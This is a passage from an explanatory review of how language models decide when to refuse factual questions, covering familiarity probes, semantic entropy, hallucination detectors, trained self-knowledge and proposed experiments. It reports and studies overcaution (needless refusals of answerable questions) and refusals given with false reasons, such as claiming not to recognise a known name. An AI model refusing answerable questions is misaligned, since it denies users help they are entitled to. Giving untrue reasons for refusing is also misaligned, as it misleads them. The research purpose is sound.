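A model can also refuse out of a general tendency that has little to do with the particular name. In Brzezinka's larger test, Gemma 4 12B refused 52–64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as special caution about biographies. If so, "I prefer not to describe people I'm unsure about" would be a more accurate explanation than "I have no information about this writer". Part of the gap could also arise because Gemma learned more about the cities than about the people.

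Steering sometimes produces a better reason for not answering. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. Qwen first gave a date, but after they added the ambiguity direction, it asked which bill they meant. The question was ambiguous, so Qwen had a true reason for not answering, and its reply showed the user how to get an answer. Adding the same direction when a question is clear could make the model ask for clarification it doesn't need.

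#### "I don't remember" and "I don't know"

In 2019, the psychologists Jennifer Coane and Sharda Umanath let people choose between "I don't remember" and "I don't know" when they couldn't answer general-knowledge questions. People were more likely to recognise the right answer later if they had said "I don't remember". Saying "I don't remember" suggests that the answer is in memory but out of reach, so a hint may help, whereas "I don't know" suggests that the person never learned it.

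Models would benefit from the same distinction, since Calderon and colleagues found that thinking mainly helps with facts a model has already stored. If a model says "I know who she is but can't recall her birth date", the user might sensibly ask it to think for longer. If it says "I don't recognise this name", checking the spelling or searching the web would make more sense. The user can't tell from a blanket "I don't know" which of these is likely to work.

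### What a calibrated gate could truthfully say

A supporter of familiarity gates can reply that the system needn't explain what caused a refusal. Suppose a gate estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly, and the model gets about 20% of questions right when the estimate is near 20%. For those questions, the system can say "I would probably get this wrong". That statement is true for most of them, whatever signal the gate uses, and it is useful to the user.

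This reply is sound, but it requires more than a good familiarity score. Brzezinka's probe learned to separate real names from invented ones. When Brzezinka used its scores to estimate whether the model's answers would be right or wrong, the estimates differed from the actual rates by 41 to 64 percentage points on average. Recalibrating the scores on the models' actual errors reduced the difference to 6 points or less. A developer therefore needs examples of the model's right and wrong answers before making any claim about the model's reliability.

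A system can be well calibrated without helping users tell which answers to trust. Bielik was wrong about 84% of the names in that test, so a system that gave every question a 16% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated, and could truthfully say "I would probably get this wrong" before every answer. The gate must also rank questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly. A gate that reads only the name gives the same estimate for Serena Williams's sport and her first dentist. It could support the claim "I get most questions about her right", but not a claim about either fact.

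How a gate triggers a refusal matters as much as how accurate the gate is. If it steers the activations and lets the model write the refusal, the model may still say that a real player doesn't exist. If it stops the model and shows a fixed message, the developer can check that message against test results. Familiarity could then help choose the message, and it may prove more useful for explaining a refusal than for deciding when to refuse. "I don't recognise this name" is a claim about familiarity, so a low reading is direct evidence for it. When the reading is high but another signal suggests that the answer will be wrong, the system could say "I know who she is, but I can't reliably give her birth date".

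## Do signals about the answer itself work better?

A system can reply "I know who she is, but I can't reliably give her birth date" only if it has a signal for whether it knows the date as well as whether it recognizes the name. Researchers have looked for such a signal once the model has read the whole question, after it has produced several answers, and while it is writing.

| Signal | What it reads | When | Extra cost |
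|---|---|---|---|
| Question probe | Activations at the question's last token | Before the answer | Almost none, once trained on the model's graded answers |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning among several answers | After all of them | Five to ten answers, plus a comparison of their meanings |
| Writing probe | Activations at each token of the answer | During the answer | Almost none, once trained on fact-checked answers |

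Signals based on the answer are generally more accurate than those based only on the question, but they can still miss errors that the model makes confidently.

### Predicting success from the question

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer trivia questions and recorded the activations at the end of each question. They subtracted the average activations for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right, and scored each new question by its position along the resulting direction. About 160 graded questions were enough to find a usable direction.

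For comparison, a second classifier used only the text of the question and none of the model's activations. Both classifiers were trained only on trivia. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on activations | Classifier on text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Country of a city | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth year of a notable person | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
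| Winner of an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so the wording of a question evidently reveals a lot about how hard it is. The probe usually did better on new subjects, but it was of little use for maths.

These results don't establish that this probe responds to the attribute as well as the name, though it could. The city questions all ask for a country and the birth-year questions all ask for a year, so within each set mainly the name changes, and a signal that tracked only familiarity might also score well. In one model, the correct birth years with the highest scores were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The probe did worse on Olympic events, where the sport and the year also vary, but those questions may simply be harder.

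### Checking whether the answers agree

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures this. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning, so that "LA" and "Los Angeles" count as one. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

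If a model gives five different names for LeBron James's first dentist, the entropy of its answers is 1.61. The entropy is 0.50 if four of the five answers agree and zero if all five agree.

Brzezinka compared semantic entropy with familiarity on the Polish athletes. Semantic entropy was worse at separating famous athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, but better at separating right descriptions from wrong ones, at 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger Bielik models. The second test still included the obscure and invented athletes, so some of that score must come from detecting unfamiliar names.

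Consistent answers can still be wrong, though. The largest Bielik model described famous athletes much more consistently than the smallest one, but some of its consistent descriptions contained an invented detail. Semantic entropy also works best for short answers, because two long answers can agree on most points and differ on the one that matters.

### Flagging inventions as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector for invented details in long answers. They had models write detailed replies about people, court cases and scientific topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and marked it as supported or not. They used these labels to train a probe that gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented detail. Each detail's score is the highest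 probability among its tokens, because in "born in 2002" the last two digits may be the only part that is wrong.

In Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, this probe scored 0.87 on long answers. A version that also adjusted the model slightly scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. On short trivia answers, the simple probe scored 0.95, while the question probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored 0.83 with the same model and trivia collection. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that waiting for the answer gives a clearly better signal.

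A score of 0.90 still leaves many errors. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the supported details, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones. If 20 details in 100 were invented, it would flag about 14 of them, along with 8 of the 80 supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model and printing "I don't know" whenever a token's score crossed the cut-off. Reducing false answers meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct ones.

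The probe is weakest when every name is real but the connection between them is false, as when a model says a real player won a tournament that someone else won. The labels are also imperfect; a person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%.

### Confident errors about known facts

A model can have the right fact but give the wrong answer with no sign of doubt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in small open models. They asked each question six times and treated the fact as known if all six answers were right. Then they changed the instructions and asked again. Llama 3.1 8B first answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

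The three base models gave wrong answers on 4% to 14% of the facts they knew, depending on the instructions. Across base and chat versions, 9% to 43% of such errors came with high certainty. These confident errors appeared under all three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy. Under ordinary-sounding instructions, they would have affected roughly 5% of known facts at most, but they are the hardest errors for a gate to catch because the subject is familiar and the model's answers agree with one another.

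Methods that refused when certainty was low caught most kinds of error fairly well but did much worse on errors the model made confidently. A probe on the answer's activations did better on these, and training it on extra examples of them helped a little more. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also describes probes that found the right option more often than the models chose it. The activations may therefore contain evidence of a mistake that does not show in the answers.

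In these cases, it would also be misleading for the model to refuse on the grounds that it doesn't know. A gate that blocked "Arctic fox" would prevent a false answer, but "I don't know Greenland's national animal" would be untrue because the model does know it. Asking the question again without the extra instructions would be more useful.

### When the judgement goes out of date

Developers often train a model further after its release, which changes what it can answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether the model's judgement of its own ability keeps up. They asked "Can you answer this question correctly?" and scored the reply by

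$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

Fu and colleagues first looked for where this yes-or-no judgement forms. They corrupted the model's internal representation of a question's subject, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and measured how far the judgement recovered. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, recovery peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network. Earlier work with the same technique had placed factual recall about one-third of the way through. The later peak is consistent with the judgement drawing on the results of recall, but the recall figure comes from other models, and Fu and colleagues caution that the location depends on the prompt and the intervention.

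They then taught new trivia answers to seven models. Accuracy rose in all seven, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the judgement's AUROC fell in six. Four of the models show how varied the damage was:

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy | AUROC of judgement | "Yes" on questions it gets wrong | "No" on questions it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 → 0.52 | 8% → 18% | 68% → 86% |
| 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 → 0.68 | 51% → 36% | 20% → 39% |
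| 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 → 0.77 | 50% → 59% | 19% → 15% |
| 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 → 0.79 | 62% → 73% | 8% → 8% |

If the judgement controlled refusals, the retrained 7B model would refuse a larger share of the questions it could answer, while the 32B model would give false answers to a larger share of those it couldn't. Changing the cut-off can't fully fix either model, because the ranking of questions also got worse. Semantic entropy also did poorly in a separate test on Qwen2.5 7B, scoring only 0.53 on new questions after ordinary training on facts.

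#### Training the judgement to follow the facts

Simply training the judgement after the facts raised its AUROC above the starting value in all seven models and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Fu and colleagues also developed a more careful method with three stages:

1. **Teach the facts with small corrections.** The model writes its own answers, and training changes only the wrong part. If it writes "I think the author was Charlotte Brontë" about *Pride and Prejudice*, it learns to put "Jane Austen" there and leaves the rest alone. The researchers save copies of the model along the way.
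2. **Train the judgement on every saved copy.** The correct reply to "Can you answer this?" is "no" for a copy that still gets the question wrong and "yes" for a later copy that gets it right. The judgement therefore has to follow the model's current knowledge and can't just memorise which questions are hard.
3. **Train the whole reply.** The model reasons briefly, judges whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. Rewards depend on both the judgement and what follows it.

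In the third stage, a correct answer earns 2 points, and a wrong answer to a question beyond the model's knowledge loses 2. Declining such a question with an acceptable explanation earns 0.5, and declining one it could answer loses 1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being able to answer, and is always correct when it can, attempting the question earns $4p - 2$ on average and declining earns $0.5 - 1.5p$. Attempting therefore has the higher average score when $p$ is above about 45%. That is a reasonable threshold for trivia, but a medical service would need different rewards. Another language model decides whether an explanation is acceptable, and an explanation it accepts may still be false.

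These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 questions it was not trained on:

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC of judgement | "Yes" when wrong | "No" when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 0.69 | 68% | 12% |
| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.60 | 60% | 28% |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.77 | 48% | 19% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.81 | 43% | 18% |

On the 5,000 questions used to teach the facts, accuracy rose from 68% to 96%. Most of the improvement in judgement came from the second stage. Ordinary training on the same facts had cut accuracy on the new questions to 55% and left judgement close to chance.

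The repaired model still classified 43% of the questions it got wrong as answerable. Before any facts were added, an existing method called EliCal matched the new method's AUROC of 0.81, although accuracy was lower. The new method is therefore most useful when a model's knowledge changes, but the training has to be repeated as facts are added. Over three rounds of new facts, the score for a judgement trained only in the first round fell from 0.80 to 0.75, while the score for one retrained each round stayed near 0.80. Fu and colleagues tested the method only on short factual questions, and the judgement of two older Llama 2 models remained at chance even after direct training.

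The trained judgement also has a weakness that Koriat found in people, which is that wrong memories raised their confidence as well as right ones. Fu and colleagues looked at 1,149 questions on which all 16 sampled answers were wrong. The average judgement was 0.41 when the answers varied most and 0.81 when nearly all of them agreed. In another test, putting false but related sentences before a question raised the judgement from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell by about one point. The untrained model was not given a matching test, so it is unclear whether the training causes the weakness.

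### Is any of this self-knowledge?

A signal could predict a model's errors because it reflects that model's own knowledge, or because some questions are hard for every model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate these explanations by asking 20 models, before they tried each question, whether they could answer it. If Claude and Gemini are both judging their own abilities, Claude should do better on questions where it says yes and Gemini says no.

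Moran and Whiting tested whether the more confident of two models does better, using a correlation that is zero when the more confident model does no better. The correlation averaged only 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and vanished among models with similar overall accuracy. Other models' judgements were at least as informative as a model's own. When GPT-4o judged each question 20 times, its judgements predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the average judgement of all the models. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 0.62 and 0.75.

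When Moran and Whiting read the replies to maths problems, they found that models trained to reason often solved the problem first and then reported whether they had succeeded. This is a sensible way to check, but it means that maths, which had looked like an exception, doesn't show that these models know in advance what they can solve.

This is strong evidence against relying on a model's stated yes or no as self-knowledge, but it doesn't settle what the activations contain. The question probe usually beat the text classifier on new subjects, so it probably detects something beyond general difficulty. The evidence from the writing probes is more mixed. A probe trained on one model detected inventions in another model's text nearly as well as in the first model's own text, typically within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC, which means that much of the information it uses isn't available only to the model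 that wrote the text.

A gate based on general difficulty can still be useful, but it will do badly on errors that only one model makes. The errors in *HACK* were mostly of this kind. Among facts that two models both knew, the sets they got wrong overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets.

Training may produce something closer to self-knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models a question in one conversation and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answer. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy on its answers and its judgements, and adjusted the model towards the copies that scored better. They measured the judgements with $d'$, which compares how often the model said "yes" to questions it got right with how often it said "yes" to questions it got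 wrong.

Training raised the $d'$ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02. Without that training, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Gemini's judgements matched its results on 91% of questions, the highest rate of the three, mainly because it got 93% right and said "yes" to 96%. Qwen2.5 3B also became better at choosing when to say "I don't know", although its training had never included that option.

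In the most interesting test, Park and colleagues taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%. Its $d'$ for these questions was 0.20. Training its judgement on ordinary trivia raised $d'$ to 0.65, though the model had never practised judging the fictional questions. The general difficulty of the questions is a poor explanation for this result, because other models wouldn't know these facts.

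Park and colleagues conclude that the improvement doesn't depend on familiar cues, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The model learned the taught questions together with their answers, so those questions should have become more familiar than the untaught ones. A model that answered "yes" to any question it had seen before would also do well. To rule this out, they would need to show the model some questions repeatedly without their answers, as Schunn and colleagues did with people.

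### A gate with two stages

Measuring familiarity takes little compute and works well for spotting names the model doesn't know. Checking the answer takes more compute but can catch errors about famous subjects, which suggests combining the two. The design below is a proposal, and the evidence so far covers only its parts.

1. Read the familiarity signal at the end of the question. If it is low, and neither the prompt nor the name itself supplies the answer, search for the name. If no search is available, say that the name is unfamiliar and ask for another spelling or more context.
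2. If the signal is high, let the model attempt an answer without showing it to the user, thinking first where direct recall looks doubtful. Check the attempt with a writing probe and by comparing several answers. Show the answer if it passes, and otherwise say that the model recognises the subject but can't give this fact reliably.

The order resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's model of human memory, in which familiarity starts a search and what comes to mind then shapes the feeling of knowing. Unlike in their model, the second stage here looks for signs that the retrieved answer is wrong. Attempting an answer first can help a lot. On 440 maths problems, Fu and colleagues found that the judgement "can I solve this?" had an AUROC of 0.60 from the question alone and 0.91 after the model had written out its full reasoning.

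Generating the extra answers takes the most computation. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions contain unfamiliar names. Five attempts at each of the other 800 make 4,000 answers, four times as many as a system with no gate. To reduce this, the system could write one answer, check it with the probe, and write four more only when the reading is close to the cut-off. If that happened for a quarter of the 800 questions, the total would be 1,600 answers. Either way, users would wait longer, because the system couldn't show an answer until it had finished checking.

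Needless refusals also add up across the two stages. To use made-up figures, if the first stage wrongly stops 10% of the questions the model could answer, and the second wrongly rejects 20% of the rest, only 72% get an answer. In return, fewer false answers get through, because each has to pass both stages. If 60% of unanswerable questions pass the first stage and 30% of those pass the second, 18% end in a false answer. The real balance would depend on where both cut-offs are set.

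The developer would need access to the model's activations and a graded set of the model's answers, and would have to recheck both stages after every update. Confident errors like "Arctic fox" could still get through, since the subject is familiar and the answers agree. For questions where such an error would be dangerous, the second stage should look up the answer even when no internal signal indicates a problem.

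## How could familiarity-based refusal be tested?

The usual test of a familiarity signal compares famous names with invented ones. A model can generally answer a basic question about Michael Jordan but never one about the invented player Wilson Brown, so the familiar questions in such a test are also the answerable ones. When the labels "familiar" and "answerable" agree on every question, a signal has the same AUROC for both, whether it responds to familiarity or to answerability. Finding out which one it responds to requires questions on which the labels disagree, rather than more names of the same kinds. Examples are a question about LeBron James's dentist, which involves a familiar name but is probably unanswerable, and one about which country a little-known French village is in, which involves an unfamiliar name but is probably answerable.

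Invented names can also differ from real ones in form. Brzezinka's activation measures separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the Bielik models had little information about either group. Some of the high score for separating famous names from invented ones may therefore come from how the invented names are built. Models can also treat invented names as familiar. Wang and Song found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of the study's made-up control names.

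Better matching solves only part of the problem. When Itai and colleagues replace a real novel with an invented one in their matched pairs, the question still becomes both unfamiliar and unanswerable.

### What current benchmarks vary

AbstentionBench has over 35,000 unanswerable questions, which Kirichenko and colleagues sorted by the reason a model should abstain: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may be out of date, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intent is unclear. For maths and science, they copied answerable problems and deleted everything before the final question. Both versions have the same topic, so a model can't do well just by abstaining on unfamiliar subjects. But nobody could solve the shortened version, so these pairs don't test whether a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

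Each question in the benchmark has one label for whether to abstain, which applies to all models. This is true even of questions about recent events, which Kirichenko and colleagues marked as unanswerable if the answer changed between the October and December 2024 versions of a dataset. A fixed label is reasonable for a question with a false premise, but it can't reflect that one model may know an athlete's birthplace when another doesn't.

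One of the 20 datasets, ALCUNA, partly separates familiarity from answerability. It has questions about real and invented species and supplies the properties of related species. A model should abstain only when those properties aren't enough to answer the question, so a question about an invented species can be answerable. But the answer comes from the prompt, so the test doesn't cover facts the model must recall.

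*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests recall and sorts replies about entities into correct descriptions, hallucinations and abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%. Llama may be the better judge of its own knowledge, but the three categories don't show how many of the declined questions it could have answered. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half of the questions. The headline rate in PHANTOMBENCH covers only invented names, so it doesn't measure needless refusals.

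### Five proposed experiments

The experiments below are proposals, though several borrow parts from existing studies. Each tests whether a model makes an error similar to one that people make. Before starting, researchers should set the gate's cut-off and decide how large a difference would matter.

| Human finding | Predicted model error | Proposed test | Result against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
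| A familiar subject makes a question feel answerable | False answers about famous entities and needless refusals about obscure ones | 1. Cross fame with answerability | The signal separates answerable from unanswerable questions about the same famous entity |
| Repeating a cue strengthens the feeling of knowing but not recall | A repeated name seems known | 2. Repeat a name without adding facts | Neither the signal nor the rate of false answers rises |
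| People mistake a new combination of practised parts for an old problem | The model accepts a false link between familiar things | 3. Swap parts between familiar questions | False answers are no more common than with unfamiliar parts |
| Wrong answers that come to mind strengthen the feeling | A strong wrong association prevents a refusal | 4. Teach one strong association or many weak ones | Both produce the same rate of false answers |
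| Familiarity is available before the answer | A gate that decides early misses what the question asks | 5. Read the signal at three points | Later readings are no better at predicting right answers |

#### 1. Cross fame with answerability

The test uses questions about famous and obscure real entities, chosen from the most-viewed and least-viewed Wikipedia pages. Counting mentions in the model's training data would be better. This is possible for OLMo, an open model trained on Dolma, the text collection that Jung and Gonen searched to check that their invented names were new. Researchers could count how often each name appears in Dolma and how often it appears with the fact needed to answer the question.

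A question counts as answerable if at least eight of the model's ten answers are right when refusals are disallowed, and unanswerable if at most two are. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers and required most of them to be right. A model that gets a question right half the time has a 36% chance of meeting their standard, but only a 5% chance of getting at least eight of ten right. Researchers should keep the questions with three to seven right answers and report them separately, because users will ask such questions too.

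The question about James's dentist is a poor choice for this test because nobody can grade the answer without a record of the dentist's name. A documented detail that few people have written about, such as the name of a player's first youth coach, would work better.

The same attributes must also appear in all four cells. If the unanswerable questions were all about youth coaches and the answerable ones all about birth dates, a signal could tell them apart just by detecting the word "coach". With the attributes balanced, researchers can compare two questions about the same person, which holds fame constant, and the same question about two people, which holds the attribute constant. A signal that tracks answerability should do well on both comparisons.

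As a control, researchers can train a classifier on the question text alone to measure how well the wording predicts whether the model will answer correctly. They should also record how often other models answer each question correctly, because a familiarity signal may reflect the question's general difficulty rather than this model's own knowledge.

An AUROC of at least 0.8 for questions about the same famous entity would be strong evidence against the prediction, while an AUROC near 0.5 would support it.

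#### 2. Repeat a name without adding facts

*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) offers a possible reason familiar cues mislead people. It proposes that memory stores the "keys" used to find an item separately from the item's content. A more familiar cue may match the keys more strongly without being more likely to retrieve the right content.

To test for a similar effect, researchers could have the model copy out a list of names and then ask it a question it can't answer about an obscure person, such as when the person was born. The person's name would appear on the list 0, 1, 5 or 20 times, and the list would give no information about anyone on it.

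The main control is a list of the same length that repeats someone else's name, to check whether any long or repetitive prompt has the same effect. Another version of the list would state the birth date once. If the model's accuracy didn't jump, the model would probably not be using the list, and finding no change in the other conditions would mean little.

Researchers would measure the familiarity signal in the question, the rate of false answers, and accuracy when the model has to answer. If repetition raised only the signal, the model's behavior would not have changed, but a gate that used the signal to decide when to refuse could still make mistakes.

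This test only loosely matches the false-fame effect in people because the list stays in the prompt. A closer match would be to train a copy of the model on the lists and then ask the questions without them. Finding no effect in the prompt version would not rule out an effect of training.

#### 3. Swap parts between familiar questions

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test for facts in the prompt. Models memorised facts that linked people with places, then had to distinguish these facts from rearranged versions. The proposed experiment would use facts learned in training instead.

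Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, and Albert Einstein won the physics prize for 1921. Swapping the prizes gives "In which year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?", which combines a familiar person with a familiar prize but has no answer. Asking when Curie won the physics prize does have an answer, because she shared it in 1903. Researchers would therefore have to check every new question by hand.

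Each name and prize would appear equally often in real and swapped questions, so that the parts are equally familiar in both. As a control, researchers would swap obscure people and obscure prizes in the same way. They would expect the model to invent more dates when the names and prizes are familiar.

Testers should also ask the model directly whether Einstein won the chemistry prize. If it answers "no" but still gives a year when asked when he won it, it has the information it needs to reject the question and fails to use it. If it answers "yes", the problem is a false belief. A reply that Einstein never won the prize is a warranted refusal with a true reason, even without the words "I don't know".

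#### 4. Teach a common wrong answer

Fu and colleagues sorted questions by how much a model's wrong answers agree. But questions with one popular wrong answer may also differ from the others in topic, difficulty or fame. Training a model on invented material would remove these differences.

Researchers could write 20 short stories about each of many invented music festivals. For half of the festivals, the same composer would attend in all 20 stories. For the rest, a different composer would attend in each. No story would name the founder, and researchers would ask the model who founded each festival. All the festival names would be equally familiar and none of the founders could be known, but only the festivals with a recurring composer would have an obvious wrong candidate.

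A third group of festivals, whose stories do name the founder, would show whether the model can learn who founded a festival from the stories at all. The prediction is that the model will refuse less often when one composer appears throughout the stories. Checking whether several answers agree may not help, because the model could name the same composer each time.

#### 5. Read the signal at three points

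This experiment reuses the questions from the first but puts an opening such as "Here is a question about LeBron James" before each one. Researchers measure the signal at the name in that opening, at the end of the question, and after the model has reasoned about the answer.

At this first mention of James, the model has not yet reached the question, so the AUROC for separating answerable questions about him from unanswerable ones must be exactly 0.5. Any other result would mean a mistake in the code. The predicted AUROC is higher at the end of the question and higher again after thinking.

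For a fair comparison, researchers should train a separate probe at each point on the same examples. After the model thinks, they would need to relabel which questions it can answer, since it may have recalled more facts. As a control, they could insert thinking of the same length about a different question, which should not help.

Reading the signal after the model has finished thinking may also reveal uncertainty that is missing from its reply. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while thinking and then gave a definite answer.

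### What to measure

Researchers should report false answers and needless refusals separately for each of the four cells. They should also give the AUROC for answerability among familiar entities alone, where fame can do little to raise the score.

A model's judgements about what it knows can match its results on most questions and still be a poor guide to when it should refuse. In results from Park and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that it didn't know the answers to 18% of the trivia questions, but it got 82% of those right when it had to answer. If it had refused whenever it made that judgement, most of its refusals would have been needless, even though its judgements matched its results on 82% of all the questions. A model that knows most of the answers has few questions it should refuse, so even if it wrongly refuses only a small share of the questions it can answer, those refusals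 can outnumber the warranted ones.

Researchers can also measure how accuracy changes with the share of questions answered. They rank the questions by the signal, then let the model answer only the top 20%, the top 40%, and so on. With a good signal, accuracy is highest when the model answers few questions. Fu and colleagues plotted this for Qwen3 8B before any extra training and found a nearly flat line, so refusing more questions did not make the remaining answers more accurate.

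Graders should never count a refusal as a correct answer. In Brzezinka's second study, one judge marked 37% of a sample of Gemma's replies as correct and another marked 20%, largely because the judges treated refusals differently.

The last measure is whether the reason given for each refusal is true. Each kind of reason needs its own check. If the stated reason is that a name is unfamiliar, researchers can test whether unfamiliarity caused the refusal by replacing the activations at that name with those from a familiar name and checking whether the model still refuses.

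### An example with 400 questions

Suppose a gate refuses questions about unfamiliar names unless the answer is easy to infer, and also refuses questions about obviously private matters. Researchers test it on 100 questions from each cell and get these invented results:

| Questions | Answered | Refused | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, answerable | 98 | 2 | 98% |
| Familiar, unanswerable | 75 | 25 | 25% |
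| Obscure, answerable | 92 | 8 | 92% |
| Obscure, unanswerable | 3 | 97 | 97% |
| All | 268 | 132 | 78% |

The overall figures look good. The gate is right on 78% of the questions, compared with 50% for a model that answers everything. It lets through 95% of the answerable questions, and 92% of its refusals are warranted. In the usual test, which includes only the first and last of the four cells, it would be right on 97.5% of questions.

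Yet the model gives false answers to three-quarters of the unanswerable questions about familiar entities, which account for 75 of its 78 false answers. Used as a signal, its decision to answer has an AUROC of 0.975 in the usual test, 0.78 across all four cells, and only about 0.62 among familiar entities.

A gate that used only familiarity would do worse. Half of the questions about each kind of entity are answerable, so it would be right 50% of the time no matter how many it let through. If it let through 98% of the questions about familiar entities and 3% of those about obscure ones, it would still score 97.5% in the usual test.

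The test should also check whether the model's stated reasons for refusing are true. Suppose the model recognises the names of all the familiar entities and none of the obscure ones, and every refusal reads "I don't recognise this name". That reason is true for the 105 refusals about obscure entities and false for the other 27. Of the 122 warranted refusals, only 97 count as honest abstentions, because the other 25 are about familiar entities and give a false reason.

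Testing equal numbers of each kind of question helps to find a weakness, but real users won't ask them in equal numbers. If 70% of their questions were familiar and answerable, 15% familiar and unanswerable, 5% obscure and answerable, and 10% obscure and unanswerable, the gate would be right 87% of the time. About 12% of all questions would still get a false answer, nearly all of them about familiar entities.

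With 100 questions in a cell, a measured rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a failure this large, but not a small difference between two gates. The margin would be wider if many questions were about the same few people, because the model's errors about one person tend to be correlated.

### Guarding against misleading results

A gate may learn the names or attributes in its training set, so researchers should hold some of both out of training for the final test. For example, a gate trained on birthplaces and occupations should also be tested on questions about spouses. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions about some names and tested them on English questions about others, then did the reverse. The probes kept 98–100% of their AUROC in the Bielik models but only 74–93% in two Gemma 4 models.

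Differences in wording can cause similar problems. In Brzezinka's first study, the questions about cities were worded differently from those about people, and probes trained on people did less well on cities. When Brzezinka used the same wording for both, the probes' AUROC on cities rose to almost 1.0.

The names in each cell should also have similar lengths and spelling patterns. The number of tokens alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.68. In the second study, Brzezinka matched the lengths, but a classifier given only the letters in each name still separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.79. Researchers should run such simple classifiers on their own materials and compare the familiarity signal with the best one.

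Researchers also need to account for having chosen the best layer from dozens. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the choice of layer, 5% of the AUROCs exceeded a cutoff that ranged from 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the model and method. An AUROC of 0.7 on a small set of names may therefore be due to chance.

If the gate works by steering, random directions of the same length provide a control, but only at strengths that leave the text readable. If a random direction turns the reply into nonsense, the lack of a refusal doesn't show that the familiarity direction is special. A direction for an unrelated property, such as whether a person is a musician or an athlete, would be a stricter comparison.

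Researchers should test the model again after any further training. Fu and colleagues taught a model new facts in three rounds. When they trained its judgement only after the first round, the share of its wrong answers that were to questions it had judged answerable rose from 46% to 75%. When they retrained its judgement after each round, the share fell to about 20%. That figure alone doesn't show whether needless refusals increased, which is another reason to report both errors.

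Finally, a model could make the same error as a person for a different reason. Steyvers and Peters explain that human confidence is usually thought to depend on people separately assessing their own thoughts, which language models may not do unless prompted. People also use cues such as how long somebody takes to reply, which models are unlikely to use in the same way.
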